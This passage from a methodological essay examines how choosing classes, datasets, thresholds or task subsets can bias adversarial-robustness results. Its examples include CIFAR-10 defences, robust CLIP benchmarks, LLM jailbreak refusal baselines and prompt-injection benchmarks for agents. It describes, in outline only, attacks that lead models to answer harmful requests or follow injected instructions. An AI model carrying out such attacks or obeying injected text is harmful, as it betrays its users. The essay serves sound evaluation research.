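| Without dog | 85.8% | 44.7% | 41.1 points | 47.9% |
| Without dog and cat | 88.3% | 48.1% | 40.2 points | 45.5% |

Dropping dogs alone moves the two measures in opposite directions, as with attack 2, though by half a point or less. Dropping cats as well lowers both, as with attack 1. Robust accuracy changes most, by 4.5 points, and the accuracy drop hardly changes. Cat has the lowest clean and robust accuracy, but its accuracy drop of 47.9 points is smaller than the 55.9-point drop of another class, which the paper doesn't name.

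The ordinary network in the same paper is a real example of attack 3, since PGD made it misclassify every image in every class. On the four classes with published figures, excluding cat and dog would raise the accuracy drop from about 93 to about 97 points and leave the success rate at 100%. The effect is small because an undefended network has no really weak class on CIFAR-10. It would be much larger for an undefended model whose clean accuracy was 95% on some classes and 60% on others.

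## Choosing datasets for pretrained vision-language and language models

Researchers can test a pretrained model such as CLIP on almost any labelled image dataset, so they choose whole datasets as well as classes and images within them. They usually test a network trained on CIFAR-10 only on the CIFAR-10 test images, where they can leave out classes or images but have no other dataset to choose. Clean accuracy varies widely between datasets. *Robust CLIP* reports that the original CLIP classifies 99.3% of STL-10 correctly but only 31.8% of FGVC Aircraft, which contains photographs of similar aircraft models.

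CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both output vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. In zero-shot classification, the researcher writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The model predicts the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. The label space is the list of sentences, so a researcher can mask a class by deleting its sentence.

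### The 13-dataset suite

*Robust CLIP* compares the original CLIP model with versions adversarially trained by two methods, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains the image encoder on attacked ImageNet images with their labels. FARE uses no labels and trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. The number after each name is the perturbation budget used in training, so FARE-4 was trained at 4/255. The test covers ImageNet and 13 other datasets, but the published average excludes ImageNet, which the defended versions were trained on.

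The table lists the 13 datasets in order of the original CLIP's clean accuracy. C is again clean accuracy, and R is the published accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255. The original CLIP's R is 0% on every dataset.

| Dataset | Content | C, original CLIP | C, FARE-4 | R, FARE-4 | R, TeCoA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Everyday objects and animals | 99.3% | 96.0% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 95.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% | 37.1% |
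| OxfordPets | Cat and dog breeds | 93.2% | 87.1% | 50.7% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Artworks and other depictions | 87.9% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 41.9% |
| CalTech101 | Objects | 83.3% | 84.7% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| Flowers | Flower species | 79.2% | 58.1% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| StanfordCars | Car models | 77.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 71.1% | 56.5% | 20.2% | 21.5% |
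| EuroSAT | Satellite images | 62.6% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 59.6% | 56.7% | 30.9% | 34.2% |
| DTD | Textures | 55.2% | 43.8% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| PCAM | Tissue images, 2 classes | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft models | 31.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The evaluation uses two attacks from AutoAttack, but one of them needs more than two classes, so it tests PCAM, which has only two, with just the other attack.

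*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) and other later papers also use 13 zero-shot datasets. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reuses the same 13 to compare its defence with TeCoA and FARE. This convention makes it harder to pick datasets that suit a new defence, but it doesn't ensure that defences face equally strong attacks. *CLIPure* reports an average robust accuracy more than twice FARE's at 4/255, but acknowledges that its attack was not genuinely adaptive. Because the attack didn't take the defence fully into account, the result may overstate the defence's robustness.

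Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extend FARE to CLIP's text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains*. Their main classification results cover ImageNet for images and AG-News, a dataset of news articles, for text.

### Leaving out the weak datasets

The next table shows what the averages in *Robust CLIP* would be if a researcher kept only the datasets on which the original CLIP reaches a minimum clean accuracy. The first row gives the published averages, and the others are calculated from the paper's figures.

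| Minimum C of original CLIP | Datasets kept | C, FARE-4 | R, FARE-4 | C, TeCoA-4 | R, TeCoA-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 61.1% | 32.4% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 12 | 64.4% | 34.9% | 57.8% | 34.4% |
| 60% | 9 | 69.2% | 35.7% | 61.2% | 35.4% |
| 70% | 8 | 75.5% | 38.7% | 66.1% | 39.0% |
| 80% | 5 | 85.1% | 52.9% | 80.4% | 53.9% |

Including only datasets with a baseline accuracy of at least 80% raises FARE-4's average robust accuracy by about 20 points, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. Dropping the four weakest CIFAR-10 classes had a smaller effect.

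The order of the two defences also changes. FARE-4 leads by 0.5 points on average over all 13 datasets, but TeCoA-4 leads by 0.2 points when the minimum baseline accuracy is 70% and by 1 point when it is 80%. FARE-4's two largest advantages are on PCAM and EuroSAT, where its baseline accuracy is low. None of these leads is convincing, because each R comes from 1,000 images per dataset, which gives FARE-4's average a margin of error of about 0.7 points over 13 datasets and 1.3 points over five. The two defences therefore seem about equally robust at this budget.

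With a minimum baseline accuracy of 70%, FARE-4's average accuracy drop rises from 28.7 to 36.8 points, while the success rate calculated from the averages rises only from 47% to 49%.

#### Whose clean accuracy sets the minimum

If a researcher keeps only datasets on which the original CLIP has at least 60% accuracy, she will keep EuroSAT, on which the defended versions score between 18% and 26%. She could instead apply the minimum to each model separately, but she may then compare the models on different images, as with the CIFAR-10 classes.

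TeCoA-2 and FARE-2, the versions trained at 2/255, have average robust accuracies of 27.0% and 20.5% on all 13 datasets at a budget of 4/255. If each model is scored only on datasets where its own clean accuracy is at least 70%, TeCoA-2 averages 48.9% on five datasets. FARE-2 averages 28.5% on those five plus StanfordCars and Flowers, where its clean accuracy is just over 70% but its robust accuracy is 4.8% and 7.1%. TeCoA-2's lead therefore grows from 6.5 to 20.4 points, partly because FARE-2 is better at recognising unaltered cars and flowers. On the five datasets included for both models, the lead is 11.4 points.

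Even the original CLIP's clean accuracy on a dataset can vary with the model's size and how researchers prepare the images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 71.1% in *Robust CLIP* but 57.1% in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). Two papers that both required at least 70% clean accuracy could therefore test on different datasets.

### Random classes and harder versions of ImageNet

Drawing classes at random avoids choosing them by accuracy. One study of CLIP defences drew 100 ImageNet classes at random, though it used them for training and kept its 16 test datasets unchanged. When the defences were trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the study's own method averaged 42.1% accuracy under attack, 9.6 points ahead of the next best. When they were trained on the 100 random classes, it averaged 24.7% and led by 0.8 points. The two training sets differ in more than their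 classes, so the draw may not explain the whole change. A single draw also doesn't show how much the result would vary with other random classes.

The same study tested CLIP on three variants of ImageNet. The original model's clean accuracy was 29.5% on ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that mislead classifiers, 46.1% on ImageNet-O, which contains images unlike the usual training data, and 63.6% on ImageNet-R. The study's defence, trained on Tiny-ImageNet, gave these results:

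| Dataset | C, original CLIP | C, defended | R, defended | Attack success rate, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 29.5% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 63% |
| ImageNet-O | 46.1% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 32% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.6% | 52.4% | 36.9% | 30% |

Requiring a clean accuracy of 50% would leave only ImageNet-R and raise the defence's average robust accuracy from 24.7% to 36.9%. It would also exclude ImageNet-A for being difficult, even though that dataset is meant to be difficult. Researchers could instead keep ImageNet-A and report the low clean accuracy on it.

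### What a working baseline means for a language model

A language model can classify texts, answer requests or carry out tasks. What counts as success before an attack depends on which of these a study tests.

| Setting | Success without an attack | What a filter on the baseline removes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The model gives the correct class | Texts it misclassifies anyway |
| Harmful requests | The model refuses | Requests it answers anyway |
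| Tasks that need tools, such as email | The model completes the user's task | Tasks it can't complete anyway |

#### Comparing models of different sizes

A comparison of small and large language models needs tasks that even the smallest can do. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on six classification tasks and one task with harmful requests. They trained a separate classifier for each classification task, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack.

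The table gives the lowest clean accuracy they recorded for the smallest and largest models. M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters. For StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the figure is the share that the model refused.

| Task | Pythia, 7.6M | Pythia, 11.6B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam: is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| IMDB: is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
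| PasswordMatch: are two strings equal? | 99.5% | 99.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| WordLength: is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Helpful: which reply is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Harmless: which reply is less harmful? | 59.4% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| StrongREJECT | Not tested | Not tested | 55.6% | 98.1% |

Howe and colleagues prefer classification for comparing model sizes because even their smallest model does well on most classification tasks. On StrongREJECT, only the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters exceeded 90% before the attack.

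Helpful and Harmless are exceptions. Each has two answers, so if they are equally common, the earlier guessing formula implies that about 64% of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers on Helpful could be lucky guesses, and about 41% of the largest Qwen2.5 model's. This makes attack success rates on these tasks harder to interpret than those on Spam. Howe and colleagues included the two tasks because developers routinely use such comparisons to train models to behave well.

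Some of their results are too large for a weak baseline to explain. On IMDB, the median success rate of one attack was almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model and below 20% against the largest. Given the clean accuracies in the table, that corresponds to a robust accuracy near 0% for the smallest model and above 76% for the largest, although their clean accuracies differ by only about 9 points. But a larger model wasn't always more robust. On Spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

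### When the baseline is a refusal

In the StrongREJECT test, another language model judges whether the tested model answered a harmful request. Howe and colleagues count an attack's successes only among requests the model refused without the attack. This matches their rule for classifiers, but here it excludes a more serious failure, since a model that answers harmful requests without an attack is already unsafe.

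Suppose an attack makes the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models each answer 30% of the requests they had refused, and both still answer all the requests they hadn't refused. The attack's success rate is 30% for both models, but the smallest had refused only 55.6% of the requests, so it now answers about 61% of the full set, compared with 31% for the largest. The two rates are also measured on different sets of requests. If the small model refuses only the most obviously harmful requests, its success rate is little evidence of how well the attack works on borderline ones.

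*Robust CLIP* reports the baseline directly in a test of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's image encoder. The researchers gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests, first with an unaltered image and then with attacked ones, and counted how many it answered.

| Image encoder | Unaltered image | Attack, 16/255 | Attack, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
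| TeCoA-4 | 14 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| FARE-4 | 13 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

At 16/255, the version with TeCoA-4 answered 35% of the requests, the same share as with an unaltered image. Without the first column, a reader could mistake this for the attack's success rate. With the original CLIP, the model answered 12 of the 40 requests with an unaltered image and 24 (60%) under attack. If those 24 include the original 12, the attack broke 12 of the 28 refusals, or 43%. The published totals don't show whether they do.

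Selecting request categories by their baseline refusal rate would change the result even more. With the original CLIP and an unaltered image, LLaVA refused 12 of 13 requests about crime (92%), but no more than 64% in any of the other three categories. A study that required a refusal rate of 90% would keep only crime, where the model answered 2 of 13 requests under attack at 16/255, so the share answered would fall from 60% to 15%. Thirteen requests are too few for a precise estimate, but the selection clearly lowers the share because it keeps the category in which the model is safest.

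### Agents that have to complete a task

An agent is a language model that uses tools to do tasks such as reading email or booking travel. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the agent will read while working for a user. The baseline, which papers call clean or benign utility, is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack.

*RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence, reports three figures on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

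- clean utility, the share of user tasks completed without an attack;
- utility under attack, the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task;
- attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The first figure has a different denominator from the other two. According to *CommandSans* (2025), AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases. Since 629 isn't a multiple of 97, some tasks must appear in more attacked cases than others, and so count more under attack.

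If hard tasks appear in more attacked cases than easy ones, utility can appear to drop even if the attack has no effect. Suppose that, without an attack, an agent completes 18 of a benchmark's 20 easy tasks and 8 of its 20 hard tasks. Its clean utility is 26 out of 40, or 65%. If each easy task appears in 3 attacked cases and each hard task in 9, an agent that behaves exactly as before completes the user's task in 126 of 240 cases, or 52.5%. The 12.5-point drop comes entirely from counting the hard tasks more often. Comparing each attacked case with the same task without an attack would avoid the problem.

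Averaging over groups of tasks also affects the result. *RAISED* weights every AgentDojo case equally, but on AgentDyn it calculates each figure separately for shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and then takes the mean of the three. Leaving out one of these groups would therefore remove a third of the weight, however many cases the group contained.

#### Low utility and the attacker's goal

A low baseline limits the measured drop for agents as it does for classifiers. *ChatInject* (2025) notes that Llama-4's low benign utility leaves it "less headroom to lose". Qwen-3, which had a higher baseline in the same study, completed 80.7% of tasks without an attack and between 22.9% and 52.4% under attack, a drop of up to 57.8 percentage points.

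Low ability can lower the attack success rate. An agent that fails the user's task doesn't necessarily achieve the attacker's goal, and it may be too weak to do either.

Suppose that, without an attack, a weak agent completes the user's task in 40 of 100 cases and a strong agent completes it in 80. The attack achieves its goal against the weak agent in 20 cases, including 16 of those 40, and against the strong agent in 28 cases, including 26 of those 80. Over all cases, the strong agent looks easier to attack, with an attack success rate of 28% compared with 20%. Over only the cases that each agent could complete without an attack, the weak agent looks easier to attack, at 40% compared with 32.5%. The rate over all cases better estimates how often an attacker would succeed against the deployed agent, while the filtered rate partly separates an agent's resistance to the attack from its lack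 of ability.

#### Choosing tasks that the agent can do

Researchers also select groups of agent tasks by baseline performance. *SecInfer* (2025) focuses on the Slack part of AgentDojo and states the reason: Qwen3-8B, the model tested, has poor utility on the other parts. It adds that a second model, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, has poor utility on every part, so testing the defence with that model would require easier tasks or a different benchmark. The Slack result also can't show whether the defence would protect a stronger model that handles the other parts well.

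High utility on a benchmark isn't enough reason to choose it if the tasks are too simple or the scoring is too crude. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five benchmarks judge success mainly by yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent called a particular function. An agent that completes a task in an unexpected way may fail such a check, which would lower its measured baseline.

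The survey also finds that, in existing benchmarks, the agent's next action typically depends only on the user's first request, not on anything the agent reads along the way. On such tasks, a defence that made the agent ignore the contents of every file could leave clean utility high, but it would fail when a user asked the agent to read a file and decide what to do next.

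## When selection becomes cherry-picking

Cherry-picking means reporting a subset of classes or datasets because its results favour the claim, whether or not the researcher knows she is doing it. The definition depends on her reason for the choice, which readers usually can't observe. A researcher who drops four classes for a good reason can publish the same table as one who drops them to improve the result. Cherry-picking is easy to confuse with three other descriptions of a selection.

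| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-blind selection | What the researcher knew: she fixed the subset without knowledge of the attack results | She draws six classes by lot and then runs the attack |
| Undisclosed selection | What the paper tells readers: it gives no selection rule | "We use a subset of six classes" |
| Inherited convention | Where the subset came from: an earlier paper | "We use the same six classes as previous work" |
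| Cherry-picking | Why the researcher reports this subset: its results favour her claim | She reports the six classes on which her defence did best |

A selection can be both outcome-blind and undisclosed, as when a researcher draws six classes at random and forgets to mention it. A researcher who openly keeps only the six classes on which her defence performs best has disclosed the selection, but she is still cherry-picking if she claims that the defence is robust on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

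Using attack results to select images isn't always cherry-picking. *MAD* (2023), a benchmark for defences, keeps only altered images that fooled a network trained on unaltered ones, so the network's accuracy on them is 0%. *MAD* states this rule, which ensures that every image has an error for defences to correct. The 0% would be misleading only if someone reported it as the network's robust accuracy.

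*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) defines the term more broadly, to include any "deliberate or random" choice of a few datasets that may be unrepresentative. That would cover an unlucky random draw. But random draws raise some papers' scores and lower others', so their errors tend to cancel out across a field, while deliberately cherry-picked subsets all err in favor of the claim.

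### The argument and its premises

The case against choosing a subset after seeing the results has five steps:

1. A benchmark has many possible subsets. There are 386 ways to keep six or more of ten classes.
2. The researcher sees the attack results before she settles on a subset.
3. She reports one subset.
4. Readers can't see the results on the others.
5. The reported figure is therefore likely to be nearer the best case than the typical one.

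Whether the last step follows depends on how many subsets she considered. The standard adversarially trained network of Tian and colleagues scored 52.1% under PGD on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and its scores on six-class subsets have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If the researcher tries several random six-class subsets and reports the best, a normal distribution gives roughly these results:

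| Six-class subsets tried | Expected score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 8 | 58% |
| 20 | 60% |
| All 210 | 63.7% |

A researcher needs about eight tries to get halfway from the typical score to the best one. With two or three tries, the figure she reports is too high but still closer to the typical score than to the best one.

For the first premise, the number of rules that a researcher could defend matters more than the number of subsets. Perhaps hardly any of the 386 subsets has a plausible rationale. No obvious rule would produce the 6 subsets, out of 210, in which TRADES overtakes MART, for example. But the number of defensible rules can still be large. *Big little lies*, a compendium of ways to reach a statistically significant result, cites a review that found 39 techniques for identifying outliers, most of which allow different cut-offs. A single rule can also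 be enough. Dropping the four weakest classes sounds reasonable, and for the network above it selects the highest-scoring of all 210 subsets.

The second premise fails if the researcher never attacked the classes she dropped. On CIFAR-10, however, she can know the likely effect of dropping cats before she runs anything, because published results have shown since 2021 that cats lower a defence's score.

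The fourth premise fails if the paper publishes its scores for every class, as Tian and colleagues did.

#### Do large test sets solve the problem?

In *The garden of forking paths*, a paper about flexible data analysis in psychology, Gelman and Loken (2013) concede that such flexibility does little harm when real differences and samples are both large. Selection might therefore seem harmless on CIFAR-10, which has 10,000 test images.

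This is true of choices that exploit noise. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured what happens when a researcher trains a model from several random starting points, called seeds, and reports the best. The measure was AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Ten seeds raised it by 0.016 on average and 100 seeds by 0.026. Every seed estimates the same underlying performance, so the gain is pure noise and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. (The paper says that the gain effectively vanishes at 5,000 samples. By the 1/√n rule alone, a gain of 0.016 at its median of about 1,900 samples would still be about 0.010 there.)

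Accuracy really does differ between classes. The network above scored 25.3% on 1,000 photographs of cats, and it would probably score about the same on a million. With more test images, we could measure the gain from dropping cats more precisely, but the gain would not shrink.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, attribute most selective reporting to researchers' uncertainty about how best to analyse data and their wish for a significant result. They cite many studies showing that people tend to resolve ambiguity in their own favour and believe their own justifications.

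Simmons and colleagues simulated the effect on random data with no real differences, where a test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. In the simulation closest to dropping a class, the researcher ran three experimental conditions and could report any two or all three. At least one of these analyses was significant in 12.6% of samples. The figure rose to 60.7% when the researcher could also choose between two outcome measures, add participants and control for gender. To show what such freedom permits, Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. Those who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard another song, and the difference was statistically significant.

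*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* simulated studies that each dropped just the one participant who fitted the hypothesis worst, and found noticeably more false positives. It points out that an unconscious bias about who looks like an outlier could have the same effect.

Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures, which correspond to these ways of choosing classes:

| Procedure | Equivalent in class selection |
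|---|---|
| Run the only test available | Score all ten classes |
| Choose one of several tests in advance | Write down six classes and then run the attack |
| Run one test, but one that depends on how the data came out | Run the attack, then drop a class for a reason that the results brought to mind |
| Run many tests and report the best | Score all 386 subsets and publish the most favourable |

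In their view, researchers mostly follow the third procedure. When critics say so, the researchers think they are being accused of following the fourth, and they reply as if they had followed the second.

Suppose a researcher tests a new attack and finds that it rarely works on frogs. She looks at the frog photographs, notices that many are blurred and drops the class. If the attack had failed on ships, she would have looked at the ships and perhaps noticed that many are tiny. She ran one analysis and had an honest reason for dropping the class, but she chose which photographs to inspect based on the attack results.

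*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* offers a partial defence of such flexibility. It simulated researchers who apply up to five outlier rules in turn and stop once an analysis is significant. This produces more false positives but also detects more real effects. The defence is relevant to studies that test whether an effect exists. Attack studies mostly measure how large the effect is, since few people doubt that PGD can fool an undefended network. A selected subset gives the wrong size even when the effect is real.

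### An empty idea that wins on 20 datasets

Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) showed how far deliberate selection can go in *The UCR Time Series Archive*. They maintain the archive, a collection of labelled time series such as heartbeat recordings, which then held 85 datasets. The archive's simplest baseline gives each test series the class of the closest training series by Euclidean distance, which compares the two series point by point.

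They wrote a fictional report about a new distance measure called FQT. It beat the baseline on all 20 datasets in the report, with error rates 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points lower. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, FQT would win all 20 about once in a million times. The figures were all real, but FQT stands for "First Quarter Truncation", and it only discards the first 25% of each series before calculating the usual distance.

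Counting a win as an error rate at least 1 point lower, FQT won on 19 of the 85 datasets and lost or drew on the other 66. The 20 published datasets must be those 19 plus Strawberry, where the error rate fell by 0.8 points. The losses were generally larger than the wins. On one dataset of medical images, the error rate rose by 23 points.

Dau and colleagues admit that readers of a real paper would have seen through such a crude method. They argue that many methods that are more complicated also do slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, and that these would be easier to present as serious contributions.

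Roque and colleagues ranked 13 forecasting models that people use in practice on common benchmark datasets, then counted how many could come first on some set of four datasets. Six could (46%), and ten could reach the top three (77%). One neural network, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a researcher could present it as the best model by choosing the right five datasets.

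Choosing classes within CIFAR-10 rarely changed the ranking of the four defences, which are weak on the same classes. Forecasting models, however, differ in which datasets they do well on. Researchers can therefore probably change a ranking more easily by choosing among datasets than by choosing among the classes of one benchmark.

### The inspector's test

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, asked whether an outsider could detect such a selection. They compared logistic regression with gradient boosting on 66 two-class datasets, and boosting was better on average. But logistic regression was significantly better on the five datasets that most favoured it, with a p-value of about 0.0026 in a standard test. That p-value assumes the datasets were not selected for their results.

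Asking for more datasets doesn't necessarily prevent cherry-picking, because the share of the available datasets that a paper reports matters as well as the number. Komiyama and Maehara prove that when the pool of datasets is large, a researcher can report results on nearly half of it and still show a significant improvement where none exists. Roque and colleagues found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong best model by about 40%. These findings are compatible because Roque's pool was small and fixed, so six datasets were close to half of it.

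The proposed remedy is an inspector who checks the published result afterwards:

1. The reporter publishes the new method's average improvement, μ_P, on n_P datasets.
2. The inspector draws n_I datasets at random from the same pool, runs both methods on them and calculates the average improvement, μ_I.
3. The inspector divides all improvements by their standard deviation, so that they are in common units, and calculates Z = (μ_P − μ_I) / √(1/n_P + 1/n_I).
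4. If Z exceeds 1.645, the inspector concludes that the reporter's selection was biased. An unbiased selection has a 5% chance of failing.

With five datasets on each side, the test detects bias if the reporter's average exceeds the inspector's by at least 1.04 standard deviations. Komiyama and Maehara repeated the random draw 1,000 times for the logistic regression claim, and the test detected the bias 959 times.

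The test assumes that improvements follow a normal distribution and that the inspector's datasets come from the same population as the reporter's. This basic version also assumes a known standard deviation, and detection is harder when the inspector has to estimate it. The guarantee of detection holds only if the reporter claims at least a minimum improvement, because a small exaggeration is hard to distinguish from chance. For example, if selection inflated the average by one standard deviation, an inspector with five datasets would notice only about 46% of the time.

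These requirements make the test poorly suited to benchmarks with few classes. For example, an inspector could apply it to the network that scored 63.7% on its six best CIFAR-10 classes. Robust accuracy has a standard deviation of about 16 points across the ten classes, so if the inspector also used six classes, the reported average would have to be about 15 points higher than the inspector's to fail the test. The average gap is less than 12 points, so even the most favourable subset would usually pass. The test is more likely to work with ImageNet's 1,000 classes or a large pool of datasets.

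A failed test shows that a subset is unrepresentative, but not why. A subset could also fail because researchers openly kept only the classes with high clean accuracy.

### Dataset choice in 28 feature-selection studies

The demonstrations show that cherry-picking can work, but not that researchers do it. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) looked for signs of bias in 28 studies, published from 1994 to 2025, of methods for choosing a model's input variables. For the 25 studies with usable results, they calculated a win rate, the share of reported datasets on which the new method beat every method it was compared with.

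| Period | Average datasets per study | Average baselines per study | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

The overall average was 78%. Ebiele and colleagues suggest that readers suspect selection when a new method clearly wins across many datasets and baselines.

The figures are weak evidence of cherry-picking. A method that really is better would also win often. A win requires beating every baseline, which gets harder as their number grows. A method with an independent 80% chance against each baseline would beat all three baselines 51% of the time but all eight only 17% of the time, so the win rate could fall even if nobody had cherry-picked a dataset. Early methods also had weaker competition, as the review acknowledges. The 28 studies were chosen by hand, and where a study reported several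 set-ups, the review recorded the one with the highest win rate, which raises the average.

A calculation in the review shows how dropping datasets with low accuracy can raise an average. A 2024 paper reported its method's accuracy on eight datasets, with an average of 83.95%. The average would have been 87.61% without nci9, a nine-class cancer dataset on which the method scored 58.33%, and 92.61% without the three datasets with the lowest accuracy. The paper kept all eight and reported that a rival method did better on nci9, at 60%. Dropping nci9 would also have hidden that result. Only four of the 28 studies used nci9, though the others may have had reasons other than low accuracy for leaving it out.

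### Four hard cases

#### A 70% threshold set after the attack

A researcher attacks a model on 13 datasets, then counts only those with a clean accuracy of at least 70%. She had already seen the attack results when she chose 70% over 60%, so they could have influenced the threshold even though the rule refers only to clean accuracy. In *Robust CLIP*'s results, that choice alone determines whether FARE-4 or TeCoA-4 comes out ahead. A dated protocol or code commit from before the attack that specified 70% would show that the results didn't influence her choice. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether she would have chosen 70% if the results had been different, so her finding should count as exploratory.

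#### A blurred class on which the attack failed

An attack paper may drop a class on which the attack failed, giving the poor quality of its photographs as the reason. *Response to Ruby et al*, part of a dispute about a brain-stimulation experiment, argues that researchers should remove data that don't measure the property of interest, regardless of the effect on error rates. By that reasoning, a sign too blurred for anyone to read should be left out of a test of sign recognition.

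Dropping a class because its photographs are blurred is sound in principle, but the same standard has to apply to every class. *A note on detecting statistical outliers in psychophysical data* recommends excluding outliers only where independent evidence supports it, such as an experimenter's observations. For image classes, people who don't know the attack results could provide that evidence by rating the photographs in every class. The exclusion is defensible if the dropped class is the only one below an acceptable standard, but it is cherry-picking if equally blurred classes stayed in the test because the attack worked on them.

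#### A subset copied from a paper that had picked it

Suppose an earlier paper chose ten classes because its own attack did well on them, and a later paper copies the list. The later researchers didn't select classes by their own results, but they may still inherit the bias, depending on what they claim. If they report their attack's success rate as typical of the whole benchmark, and their attack resembles the earlier one, the figure will probably be too high. If they claim to beat the earlier attack, the copied list puts them at a disadvantage, because it contains the classes on which that attack did best. Results on the dropped classes would show how much bias they inherited.

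Following a convention also protects less against cherry-picking when there are several to choose from. Gelman and Loken describe a study of women's clothing whose researchers defended their definition of peak fertility, days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, as standard practice. A similar study in the same journal that year used days 7 to 14, and compared them with a different set of days. Attack studies on LISA likewise offer precedents for keeping 16, 17, 18 or 26 sign types. Readers need to know whether the researchers picked their precedent before they saw their results.

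#### A threshold computed on the model under test

A paper might claim that a defended model is robust after testing it only on classes where that model's clean accuracy is at least 70%. This isn't necessarily cherry-picking, because the researcher may have fixed the rule and the list of classes before running any attack. But the selection depends on the model's own mistakes, so a defence that lowers clean accuracy on hard classes to below 70% makes the test easier by excluding them.

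Chance can also affect which classes are selected. Rubin (2017), in a paper on the garden of forking paths, discusses researchers who drop a question from a questionnaire because it looks unreliable in their sample, when they might have kept it with another sample. The same can happen with classes. Suppose a model's true clean accuracy is exactly 70% on every class, with 50 test images per class. Slightly more than half the classes will reach the threshold by luck, and their measured accuracy will average about 75%. If an attack then makes half of the correct answers wrong, robust accuracy on these images will be about 37% instead of 35%, although no class is easier than another.

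Settling this case requires the list of classes that a separate reference model would select, and the defended model's score on that list. If that list matches the original, or the score barely changes, it doesn't matter which model was used to set the threshold.

### What an unexplained subset can prove

Dau and colleagues quote three papers that used 22, 11 and 48 datasets from their archive without saying why. They don't accuse any of the researchers of cherry-picking, and allow that perhaps nobody who published such a paper meant to deceive. The researchers may have chosen the datasets on a whim unrelated to accuracy. But Dau and colleagues write that, for an outsider, it is "essentially impossible to know" whether a selection was fair. The same is true of an attack study that tests six classes without explaining the choice. Readers can't conclude that the researchers picked the classes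 because of their results, but they also can't treat the score as typical of the benchmark.

A stated reason helps only if it explains the choice. Dau and colleagues approve of a paper that gave its slow algorithm as the reason for using 17 small datasets. They reject lack of space as an excuse for leaving out datasets, since one scatter plot can show results for any number of them.

Inconsistent numbers can show that a paper selected its data. *Big little lies* reports that psychology articles that mention no exclusions often contain sample sizes that don't match their statistics, which suggests that some exclusions went unreported. A robustness paper that describes ten CIFAR-10 classes but reports 8,000 test images would have a similar mismatch, because the full test set has 1,000 images per class. The mismatch wouldn't show why the other 2,000 images were left out.

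Nobody appears to have audited adversarial robustness papers for cherry-picking, though such a study may exist and be hard to find. Two reviews come close. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) assessed 32 studies of attacks that change one or a few pixels. It scored their reproducibility, methodological rigour and dataset diversity, and warned that narrow test settings may limit how far the findings generalise. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data, such as fraud detectors. Twelve of these studies tested on a single dataset and 22 on two. Of the 61 datasets used, 32 appeared in only one study.

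When so many datasets are used only once, researchers can easily choose favourable ones, and their results are hard to compare. This doesn't show that anyone has cherry-picked. The review gives innocent reasons for a narrow choice, such as a study's focus on one application or the high cost of building a new dataset.

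## What to report so that results can be compared

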